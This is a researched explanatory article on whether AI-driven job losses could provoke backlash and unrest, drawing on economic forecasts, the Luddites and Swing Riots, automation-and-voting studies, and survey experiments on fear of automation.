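# Neo-Luddite backlash and social unrest as a risk of AI job displacement

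## The argument that job loss to AI leads to unrest

AI executives and some economists have warned that artificial intelligence could put people out of work faster than they can find new jobs. Scholars of politics and terrorism have warned that this could lead to a populist backlash in elections, rioting, or attacks on AI companies and their buildings. Mass unemployment had not occurred by December 2026, so the warnings rest on forecasts and on history, especially that of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and about 1816 in disputes over pay, skill and working conditions. They destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months.

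Displacement here means the loss of a job, or of the tasks that made it up, because a machine or AI system now does the work. Backlash is opposition that goes beyond negative opinion to concrete demands or action against AI, its makers or its users. Unrest means collective disorder such as riots, arson or machine-breaking, as distinct from lawful strikes, protests and votes. A ballot measure against a data center is therefore backlash but not unrest, while a lone gunman is hard to classify because the act isn't collective. A neo-Luddite is a modern opponent of some or all new technology. The writer Chellis Glendinning tried to reclaim the name in a 1990 manifesto, but many people still use it as an insult, and many of its targets reject it.

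### From a lost job to a changed policy

The argument is a series of steps, each depending on the one before. AI takes over work, and people lose their jobs. They and those around them feel the loss and blame AI for it, rather than trade, a recession or a bad manager. Lawful remedies such as elections, unions and the courts seem closed to them or too slow, so they act together. Their action then changes how firms deploy AI, or it changes politics, through either compensation (making up workers' losses with money or insurance) or restriction (limiting the technology itself).

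Any step in this argument could fail, and some steps are easier to check than others. Labor statistics show whether jobs are disappearing. Records of machine-breaking in England, including the rural Swing Riots of the 1830s, offer evidence on whether job loss leads to collective action and whether that action slows the adoption of machines. Surveys and experiments can show whether people who fear for their jobs blame AI, and what they want done about it. Strikes and attacks since 2023 offer evidence about who acts and what reasons they give. The belief that lawful remedies are no longer available is the hardest step to observe, because researchers mostly have to infer it from what people did next.

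Unrest may also begin before anybody has lost a job. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before it arrives, because people respond to what they believe is happening. He compares this to a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. If he is right, low unemployment is less reassuring than it looks. The argument that job loss leads to unrest also becomes harder to test, because unrest during full employment would count in its favor too.

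### Grievances and the search for someone to blame

In April 2026, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, published a detailed theory of the middle of the chain from job loss to unrest. Most research on AI and terrorism concerns how violent groups might use AI. Veilleux-Lepage asks whether AI is creating the conditions in which political violence has started in the past, even if no violent group ever uses it.

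He sorts the grievances into three domains:

- **Economic order:** lost jobs, wealth piling up in a few companies, and the electricity and water costs that data centers impose on the places around them.
- **State and institutional power:** governments that fail to regulate AI, governments that use it for surveillance or for choosing targets in war, and the fear of a catastrophe that institutions are too slow to prevent.
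- **Social and personal fabric:** isolation, the loss of an identity built on work, and direct injury, such as the suicide of a 14-year-old after long exchanges with a companion chatbot.

Job loss is one of many grievances in Veilleux-Lepage's account, so a good deal of anti-AI violence could occur without unemployment causing it. The grievances also reinforce each other. A worker may see a layoff as abandonment by the state and then feel humiliated by it. Veilleux-Lepage draws on earlier research by Noam Gidron and a co-author, who found that a perceived fall in social standing predicts support for the radical right better than material circumstances do.

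Veilleux-Lepage connects the domains through the accountability gap, his term for harm by AI-mediated decisions for which no identifiable person seems responsible. For example, an automated system may replace a worker whom no executive singled out, or an algorithm may deny a benefits claim under rules set months earlier by designers who knew nothing of the claimant. He expects people to blame whoever or whatever is visible instead: chief executives, researchers, the local politician who voted for a data center, the data center itself, or the substation that feeds it. The gap might otherwise discourage violence, since research on political violence finds that a nameable target helps turn discontent into action. The alleged attacks of April 2026 on the homes of an AI executive and a city councilman seem to fit his account. He also expects that when executives hire guards, attackers will switch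 to less protected targets, such as researchers on open campuses and officials without security.

The accountability gap applies better to a denied benefits claim than to a layoff. A laid-off worker usually knows which employer made the decision, and some employers openly give AI as the reason. But a graduate who applies for forty jobs and hears nothing cannot identify a decision or a person to confront. The gap should therefore matter most if AI affects employment mainly by reducing hiring.

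Veilleux-Lepage presents this as a framework. He did not test it on a representative dataset, and he does not forecast when or how often violence will occur. He raises the most obvious objection, which is that hundreds of millions of people live with the anxieties he describes, and fewer than a handful stand accused of acting on them. He answers that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory much less useful for prediction. He counts perceived grievances as well as real ones, and almost anyone who attacks an AI company will have one.

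### Anxiety, backlash and two percentage points

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political economist Andrew Hall (2026) focuses more on elections than on violence. He distinguishes anxiety, the worry and dislike that polls measure, from backlash, which he defines as including concrete demands for punitive policies. In May 2026 he saw plenty of anxiety in the United States but no backlash yet. He guesses that backlash will come if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and there is a clear public story that AI is to blame.

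The figure is arbitrary, as Hall says, but there is some reasoning behind it. Recent estimates associate each extra percentage point of unemployment with a loss of about one point of vote share for the president's party, and a two-point loss would have cost Donald Trump the 2024 election. Hall concedes that these estimates come from periods when output and employment mostly moved together, so they may not apply to an economy that grows while losing jobs. A swing of that size can decide a close election, but it is much less serious than a riot. His threshold is best read as a guess about when politicians would start to compete over AI, not about when people would start to break the law.

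Job losses may also anger people who keep their jobs. Hall draws on Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing. For example, a nurse with a safe job may change her vote because her son cannot find his first job.

Hall thinks this anger would be unusual because it would arise during what he calls "jobless prosperity", in which AI raises output while destroying jobs. In an ordinary recession nearly everyone suffers, and he suggests that the New Deal was possible partly because the financial elite of the 1930s had also taken losses. In jobless prosperity, the unemployed would watch other people get rich. He expects voters to be furious at being shut out of a boom, whereas a slump would only make them anxious. He finds the closest precedents in the Industrial Revolution and, on a smaller scale,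 in American job losses to Chinese imports.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues, who work for a research institute within the AI company Anthropic, model an economy of this kind in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Workers receive 45 percent of national income, down from 60 percent today, and close to a fifth of cognitive workers are out of a job. Pay in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) is 11.5 percent lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34 percent higher. Office workers would have the grievance Hall describes, but electricians would have little to complain about, so a single angry majority is less certain than the phrase "jobless prosperity" suggests. Hall doubts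 that anyone can say who would lose work first.

### The forecasts against the threshold

US unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). From that level, unemployment would have to rise to 6.0 percent to meet Hall's condition.

In the best-known forecast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Academic economists expect much less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, whose final sample included 69 economists. Their overall median forecast was unemployment of about 5 percent in both 2030 and 2050. The median rose to about 6 percent in both years when they were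 asked to assume "rapid" progress, meaning that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance.

There is a third set of figures, which are scenarios and not forecasts. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to theirs, and unemployment rises by only a tenth of a point in the modest one. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's likely abilities and spread. Run through the model, the typical answers imply unemployment of around 5 percent by 2030, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

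| Forecast or scenario | Date | Unemployment | Rise from 4.0 percent | Two-point rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, all things considered (Karger and colleagues) | 2030 and 2050 | about 5% | about 1 point | No |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid (Karger and colleagues) | 2030 and 2050 | about 6% | about 2 points | Only just |
| US adults' typical answers, run through the model (Anthropic) | 2030 | about 5% | about 1 point | No |
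| Extreme scenario | 2030 | 11.9% | 7.9 points | Yes |
| Amodei's warning of May 2025 | by 2030 | 10–20% | 6–16 points | Yes |

On the economists' central view, the backlash Hall describes would not happen. If AI progress is rapid, the result is so close to the threshold that rounding could decide whether it is reached. If Amodei is right, the country would exceed the threshold several times over.

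The unemployment rate, however, leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the economists expect the larger change there. Under rapid progress, they forecast that labor force participation, the share of adults working or seeking work, will fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. With unemployment at 6 percent, the share of adults who have a job would drop from roughly 60 percent to 52 percent. The two-point rise in unemployment accounts for little more than one point of that drop. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in participation to AI, the equivalent of around 10 million jobs, and the rest to aging and other trends. The economists disagreed widely, and their pooled forecasts for participation in 2050 under rapid progress range from about 45 to 65 percent.

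A country could lose millions of jobs in this way and barely meet Hall's trigger. His vote-share estimates cannot show whether people who leave work over 25 years become as angry as people who lose it in a year.

### How many jobs AI has taken so far

Companies have attributed relatively few layoffs to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, while US employers laid off 1.6 million people for all reasons in September 2026 alone. The Goldman count covers only cuts that companies announced and attributed to AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include some layoffs for which AI was a convenient excuse. Goldman's model put AI's net drag in the industries it affects at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

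Announced job cuts that employers blame on AI have not been rising lately. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 of them in May 2026, about 40 percent of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. Since 2022, data center projects have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

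The damage so far appears mostly in hiring and among particular groups. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an August 2026 Stanford study found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations (those in which AI could do much of the work) about 19 percent lower than expected. The cause is disputed. Researchers using Danish data found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI, and Hall notes that recent US graduates began to fare worse than other workers in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that displacement hurts workers aged 35 and over the most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer.

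### New work, and how fast it comes

Many economists expect displaced workers to find other work, as workers did after earlier waves of automation. A job consists of many tasks, and when a machine takes over some of them, the rest can become more valuable. New tasks also appear. Anthropic gives the example of a nurse who checks how well an AI system sorts incoming patients. In standard economic models, technology has no lasting effect on total employment. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also pointed to electrification and the personal computer, which took decades to change the economy.

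Opinions vary even at Anthropic. Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had acknowledged by May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people may all end up doing the other 10 percent. But in an essay that June, he still thought large and lasting job loss quite likely, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported.

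Those who disagree with the optimists usually accept that new work will come but dispute the timing. In Korinek and colleagues' model, a software engineer cannot easily become an electrician, so the more people who must change occupation at once, the longer they stay unemployed. Veilleux-Lepage makes a political version of this argument, which he calls the tempo problem. Safety nets, labor law and retraining schemes take years or decades to adapt, and if displacement outruns them, people may conclude, often correctly, that they have no lawful remedy.

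The faster AI displaces workers, the more it raises unemployment at any given moment. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Goldman estimate that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers over the whole transition. As a rough calculation, if each of them needed six months to find a new job and the losses were spread evenly over ten years, unemployment would be a little under half a percentage point higher, and few voters would notice. If the same losses occurred over two years, it would be about two and a quarter points higher, enough to meet Hall's condition.

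Goldman's economists doubt that the losses will be evenly spaced. Routine jobs such as clerical work and machine operation disappeared in steps, during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not come back. The bank forecasts no recession for 2027 and expects AI displacement to have a larger effect after that. If the displacement coincides with a downturn, the downturn alone could raise unemployment by two points. Unrest would then depend on the other half of Hall's condition, the public story about what caused the losses. People might blame AI for jobs that the recession destroyed, or fail to blame it for jobs that it destroyed itself.

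## Riots and votes after earlier waves of automation

### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites broke machines during a slump, so historians have asked how much of their anger was about technology. The war with Napoleon had disrupted trade, and unemployment and prices were high between 1810 and 1812. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. Nottinghamshire knitters smashed the wide frames that employers used to make cheap, inferior goods. Yorkshire croppers, skilled workers who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, broke the shearing frames that could do their job. Lancashire weavers attacked steam-powered looms.

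Luddites also held public demonstrations and wrote letters to employers and officials, explaining their reasons and threatening more attacks. Letter writers in the Midlands appealed to the authority of the Company of Framework Knitters, a recognized body that already negotiated with employers. Workers in the northwest had no such body and were more likely to use their letters to ask the government for higher minimum wages and an end to child labor.

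The government responded with force. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and about 12,000 troops helped suppress the movement, more than the Duke of Wellington had led into Portugal in 1808. In Yorkshire four Luddites ambushed and killed a mill owner, William Horsfall. One of them informed on the other three, and the authorities hanged them. Prosecutors charged more than 60 men, many with no connection to the movement, at a mass trial in York in January 1813, and the court acquitted 30. Hangings and transportation to penal colonies soon ended the movement, apart from scattered attacks.

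In a 1952 essay, Eric Hobsbawm described machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot", challenging an older view that the Luddites were simply hostile to machines. Workshops were scattered across the countryside, which made large strikes impractical, but a few men with hammers could stop an employer's production for weeks. Malcolm Thomis argued in 1970 that machines were only a convenient target. His argument fits Nottinghamshire well, since many of the men who broke frames there also worked at them, but it is less true of the croppers, whom the shearing frame threatened with mass unemployment.

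The two kinds of machine-breaking require different settlements. An employer could have satisfied many of the knitters by paying them more, but to satisfy the croppers he would have had to give up the machine or find them other work.

### Threshing machines and the Swing Riots

The Swing Riots allow a better test of whether machines cause unrest, because researchers can compare thousands of places that had threshing machines with thousands that did not. Farm laborers spent the winter threshing by hand, separating grain from its husks, and the work provided up to half of their income in those months. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Courts sentenced 252 people to death, though only 19 were hanged.

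Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located threshing machines by searching 60 regional newspapers published between 1800 and July 1830. They found 549 advertisements that mentioned a machine, either because a farm for sale or lease came with one or because a manufacturer was listing its customers. They added machines recorded in official farming surveys and matched the results to 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in parishes without one.

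Winter unemployment in the countryside was also about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread. Andrew Hall guesses that a rise of the same size would set off a backlash against AI, but he is referring to the national unemployment rate, and the laborers of 1830 were much closer to hunger than most modern workers.

### Soil, machines and riots

The higher rate of rioting in parishes with machines does not prove that the machines caused the riots. Farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Parishes with machines may also have differed in other ways that made riots more likely. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable, which must affect whether a parish had machines but have no other influence on rioting.

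Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat. Farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter ground because Britain's heavy clay soils were hard to work, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines. If those parishes also had fewer riots, and nothing else about the soil explains it, having fewer machines must be the reason.

Caprettini and Voth estimated that a parish made up entirely of heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. These figures allow for differences in population density, the share of farm workers and distance from the first riot, among other things. Dividing the effect on riots by the effect on machines gives the number of riots per machine:

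−0.218 ÷ −0.034 ≈ 6.4

A simple regression, which compares parishes without using soil, gives 0.39 riots per machine. Caprettini and Voth expected this estimate to be too low, partly because cautious farmers avoided machines in restless places and partly because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the records caught roughly one machine in nine, the soil-based estimate of 6.4 riots per recorded machine becomes about 0.7 per real machine. This rough correction brings the two estimates much closer together.

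Even so, 6.4 is probably too high. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so at 6.4 riots each they would have caused about 0.40 riots per parish, more than the actual average of 0.31. Unrecorded machines do not explain the excess, because counting them would lower the estimated number of riots per machine in the same proportion. The estimate's 95 percent range is wide, from roughly 3.2 to 9.5. At the bottom of that range, machines would account for about two-thirds of the riots.

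More seriously, soil may have affected rioting other than through threshing machines. For example, a bad wheat harvest in 1830 could have hurt wheat-growing parishes whether or not they had machines. Caprettini and Voth found no link between heavy soil and poor relief, occupations, population density or riots before 1830. This makes a long-standing difference between the parishes unlikely, but it cannot rule out something peculiar to 1830. There is good evidence that threshing machines increased rioting, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

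### Other work, common land and bad harvests

Machines led to less rioting where laborers could find other work in a growing town nearby. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centers. In the nearer half, each machine was associated with about a third as many riots as in the farther half.

Enclosure had the opposite effect. Landowners had taken over common land where laborers used to keep a cow or a few sheep, leaving many families entirely dependent on wages. The link between machines and riots was much stronger in districts with more enclosure. Some historians doubt that enclosure mattered much, since the heavily enclosed Midlands stayed mostly quiet and Hobsbawm and George Rudé traced only three of 1,475 incidents directly to it. Both findings could be right if enclosure started few riots by itself but left laborers with nothing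 to fall back on when a machine arrived. Parts of the Midlands also had other jobs, in potteries, coal mines and ironworks.

The results for towns and enclosure come from simple regressions, because the soil method is too weak to use on only half the parishes at a time. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive.

A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire. Somebody will always throw a match, he argues, so we need to explain why the forest was dry. He thinks better welfare support would have made the riots less likely.

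### What the riots changed

If the rioters had succeeded in getting rid of the machines, that would matter a great deal for AI. An earlier version of the Swing study, *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. The article published in 2020 does not include this finding, and without it the study is not good evidence that unrest delays technology. Some farmers agreed to raise wages after the riots, but many later broke their promises.

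The riots had a clearer effect on national politics. At most 3 percent of the English population could vote in 1830, and most of the large industrial cities had no seats in Parliament. The Whigs wanted to give seats to the cities and votes to more property owners, and the Tories opposed this. In March 1831 the reform bill passed the House of Commons by a single vote, and the general election that followed was in effect a referendum on it.

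In *Democratization under the threat of revolution* (2015), Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung toward the Whigs and their Radical allies. By the lowest estimate, the riots explain about half of the increase in the reformers' share of seats between 1830 and 1831. The other estimates are two to five times as large. As a check, they looked at the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots, and found that the riots did not predict its results.

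Rural unrest seems to have had less effect on the members of Parliament who had voted on the bill in March 1831. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) finds that urban violence had some influence on their votes but rural violence did not, and that peaceful campaigning played an important role. The two studies are compatible, since people who lived near the rural violence may have been more frightened by it than the politicians in London were.

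The Reform Act of 1832 did not give farm laborers the vote, and the Whig government behind it had also put down the riots. Unrest helped to change the constitution by frightening people who already had power, and they chose a reform that served their own interests.

### Robots and the radical right

The spread of industrial robots seems to have changed how some factory workers in modern Europe vote. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

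It was hard to work out who had lost from automation. If a car worker loses his job to a robot and becomes a janitor, a measure based on his current job would classify him as safe. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated what job each person would probably have had before robots spread, given their age, sex, education and region. They combined this estimate with a score for how easily machines could do each job and with how fast the person's country was installing robots.

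People who were more exposed by this measure were more likely to vote for the radical right. According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked, someone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to do so than someone at the 25th. This is a large effect because average support for these parties was about 5 percent, but most exposed people still voted for somebody else.

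One weakness is that age, sex, education and region influence people's politics for many reasons besides robots. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research, tried to address this by comparing people of the same occupational class with similar values. This made the estimated effect about a quarter smaller. The 2019 version also used official election results from 14 countries. In those results, a typical difference in exposure between regions (one standard deviation) added 1.8 percentage points to the radical-right vote, which averaged 5.7 percent.

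These voters' move to the right is puzzling, since people in jobs at risk of automation tend to want more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest that promises of redistribution had become less believable, and that automation had weakened the unions that had connected factory workers to left-wing parties. Nationalist parties also promised protection in general terms, and many voters do not separate the effects of technology from those of trade. In one experiment they cite, participants deciding whom to lay off chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a generic restructuring.

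Workers who lose out to a machine may become angry and change their vote but blame immigrants or foreign competitors. This possibility is a problem for the argument that job loss leads people to blame AI. A politician could then win these workers' votes without proposing to restrict automation.

### Lost income and lost status

A good factory job provided both pay and social status, so it is hard to tell which loss matters more. Gidron and Peter Hall, who linked low status to support for the radical right, also found that the social status of less-educated men fell between the late 1980s and 2014, compared with earlier generations. They argue that these men would have lost status even if their wages had held up, because society had come to value hard work less and knowledge more.

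The robot research partly supports this. *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022) quotes Stanig as saying that people more exposed to automation also tend to perceive threats to their social status. But exposure still predicted radical-right voting after Anelli and colleagues controlled for status threat, so status is probably not the whole explanation.

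People may also react before they lose anything. The 2019 version of the study found much the same pattern when it looked only at employed people and judged their exposure by the jobs they held. These voters had not lost their jobs to robots, or had already found new ones in occupations that were also at risk. They may have feared for their pay, their standing or both.

### Early studies of AI and voting

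Studies of AI exposure and voting disagree so far, partly because they measure different things.

In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) studied job vacancies for AI work in US counties. Between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, a county where this demand rose by one standard deviation gave the Democrats 3.4 percentage points more of the vote. The researchers think voters were rewarding a good local economy and that new AI jobs attracted educated people who lean left. But a Democrat was president at the time, so it is hard to separate support for the left from support for the party in power. The effect is also surprisingly large for a standard deviation of only about a tenth of a percentage point in AI's share of vacancies. The most important limitation is that the study measures jobs that AI created, so it doesn't show how people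 vote when AI takes their jobs.

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) found that people in western Europe whose occupations were more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that they expect AI to make them more productive and raise their pay. If so, their politics could change quickly once they stopped expecting to gain.

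*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* found, by contrast, that across 26 European countries, people in occupations more exposed to AI showed more support for the radical right. It measured exposure by comparing AI patents with the tasks in each occupation. Most of its survey data predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the voters can hardly have been reacting to chatbots. People in the occupations it rated as more exposed may have had other reasons for discontent.

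### From farm laborers to office workers

The Swing Riots were an unusual response to automation, which is why researchers study them. Voth notes that more than 90 percent of jobs have disappeared since the Industrial Revolution, mostly in steps that affected only a few percent of workers at a time. Telephone operators did not attack the exchanges when automatic dialing replaced them. Threshing was different because it employed much of the rural workforce for months, and the machine created no skilled jobs for the people it replaced. AI would have to displace office workers quickly and in large numbers to resemble the threshing machine, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

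Office workers also have options that farm laborers lacked. They can vote, and many can afford a lawyer or live on savings for a while. This makes an electoral backlash more likely than riots, at least at first. If nothing changed after several elections, though, their anger might not stay confined to voting.

Living near a city may protect workers displaced by AI less than it protected farm laborers displaced by threshing machines in 1830. A laborer could walk to a town where factories were hiring for work that threshing machines did not threaten. An accountant in a large city has hundreds of employers nearby, but many of them could adopt the same AI systems at the same time. The remaining jobs might be in nursing or construction, which would require retraining and, for some, mean a loss of status.

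The robot studies cover a more recent period, but they mostly describe industrial workers with less education. People exposed to AI live in different places and start with different politics. Brookings (2026) found that 62 of the 100 most AI-exposed US counties voted Democratic in 2024, which it attributes to the kinds of jobs there. These voters may not turn to the radical right as European factory workers did. They could vote against whichever party is in office, or push the Democrats toward stricter rules on AI.

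## Surveys, strikes and attacks since 2023

### Widespread concern, low priority

In a September 2026 poll, 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

Jobs are a large part of this concern, though not all of it. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. They interviewed a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and who felt he had no control over it. But people can rate any number of goals as important in a poll of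 this kind, and most also gave high priority to economic growth and limiting environmental harm.

The same poll offers weak evidence on whether people think they have no lawful remedy. Thirty-nine percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 67 percent disapproved of Donald Trump's record on it, but people distrust politicians on many subjects and still vote.

Very few Americans seem to have based their votes on AI in the November 2026 midterms. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI came last in post-election polling, at 1 percent of what drove people's votes. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for everything else. Before the election,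 the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in a Gallup poll described in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

These rankings may understate fears about jobs, because a voter who expects to lose her job to AI could answer "the economy". Respondents are also more hostile when a question names a target. Buchanan said that when his firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data center in their community.

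Voters who would welcome a crackdown when a pollster suggests it did not choose their candidates for that reason, although a crackdown sounds like the kind of demand that Andrew Hall counts as backlash. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event where Buchanan spoke that the voters he heard weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. They felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. A politician could turn that feeling against AI or against many other things.

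### Telling people that AI may take their jobs

Three survey experiments tested whether fear of losing a job changes people's politics by randomly assigning participants different texts to read. Polls cannot show this, because people who are afraid may differ from others in many ways.

The oldest experiment had the largest effects. In March and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 US workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was about 35 percent. They then showed half the workers an average estimate for their occupation next to their own guess, and gave the other half no further information. An estimate of 40 percent would be bad news for a worker who had guessed 10 percent and good news for one who had guessed 70 percent.

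Workers whose figure was at least 50 points worse than they had guessed wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher and a universal basic income roughly twice as large. They also rated their chance of joining or staying in a union 9.3 points higher. Milder bad news raised that rating by 2.8 points. Neither made workers more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation, and the index of populist attitudes did not change significantly.

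These effects are much smaller than the differences between worried and unworried workers. In the group that received no information, people with no fear of automation wanted an average income tax rate below 15 percent, while people certain of losing their job wanted a rate of about a third. The gap is more than 18 points, compared with the 4-point effect of very bad news. Some workers may not have believed the figure they saw, but much of the gap probably reflects other differences between worried and unworried workers.

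UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 survey of 2,440 US adults by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group saw no date. Support for retraining, a basic income and other policies barely changed, whichever date people read. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job, perhaps because the earlier dates seemed less believable.

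The largest of the three experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), was preregistered and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician. They then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three real petitions on Change.org.

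The pessimistic statement made people 6.7 percentage points more likely to want intervention and 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses, but it did not significantly change their willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered that willingness by 3 and 3.5 points. Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicizing AI reduces mobilization is too broad, because a politician stirring up anger about AI would use something like the pessimistic statement, which did not significantly reduce willingness to sign.

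About 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. Part of the drop may have occurred because the link came at the end of the survey rather than straight after the question. More than half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, which called for promoting the technology as well as protecting workers. Battiston and colleagues note that 3 percent of the US population would still amount to 6.8 million signatures. Outside a survey, though, someone would first have to write the petition and bring it to people's attention.

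| Experiment | What people read | Effect on policy views | Effect on willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golin and Rauh, 2022 | Risk of job loss in their own occupation | Bad news raised the taxes and transfers they wanted | Bad news raised intentions to join a union |
| Menon and Zhang, 2024 | A date for AI that could replace many workers | Almost none | Not a main outcome |
| Battiston and colleagues, 2024 | A politician's statement about AI and jobs | Pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention | None from the pessimistic statement; the other two reduced it |

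### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that people respond more to news about their own job than to news about the economy. Golin and Rauh gave workers a figure for their occupation and showed them how far it was from their own guess. Menon and Zhang gave readers a date for a change that would affect nearly everybody, and readers could assume that it would spare them. The political statements that Battiston and colleagues used did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. In an earlier experiment that Golin and Rauh cite, information about the whole economy changed people's view of the general risk, but it did not change their policy preferences or their view of the risk to their own occupation.

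Menon and Zhang's sample may also have been too small to detect some effects. If their four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. A comparison between two groups of that size would often miss a shift of less than about eight percentage points in a yes-or-no answer, and most of the effects in the other two experiments were smaller than that.

Findings also differ on what frightened workers want. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, the clearest demands were for compensation through taxes and transfers, and the results for a robot tax were inconclusive. Battiston and colleagues describe a more recent study in which workers who watched videos of AI performing the core task of their occupation became more supportive of restrictions, including an automation tax and AI regulation, but not of ordinary redistribution. Seeing a machine do their work may draw workers' attention to the machine in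 a way that seeing a percentage does not. Battiston and colleagues also cite a study in which promising to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was technology than when it was offshoring. This fits the tendency of some displaced workers in Europe to blame foreigners.

All of these experiments are poor substitutes for losing a job. Reading a text takes a few minutes, whereas a layoff can mean months without pay, lost standing and the end of daily contact with colleagues. The effects of a text also fade. When Battiston and colleagues went back to 2,991 of their participants about two months later, they found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups.

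For these reasons the experiments probably understate how angry real job losses would make people. They could also overstate the action that would follow, since saying you will join a union is easier than joining one. The experiments also test people one at a time, and no survey has reproduced the conditions of the Swing riots, in which people acted in groups, among neighbors who had lost the same winter work.

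### Strikes over AI and automation

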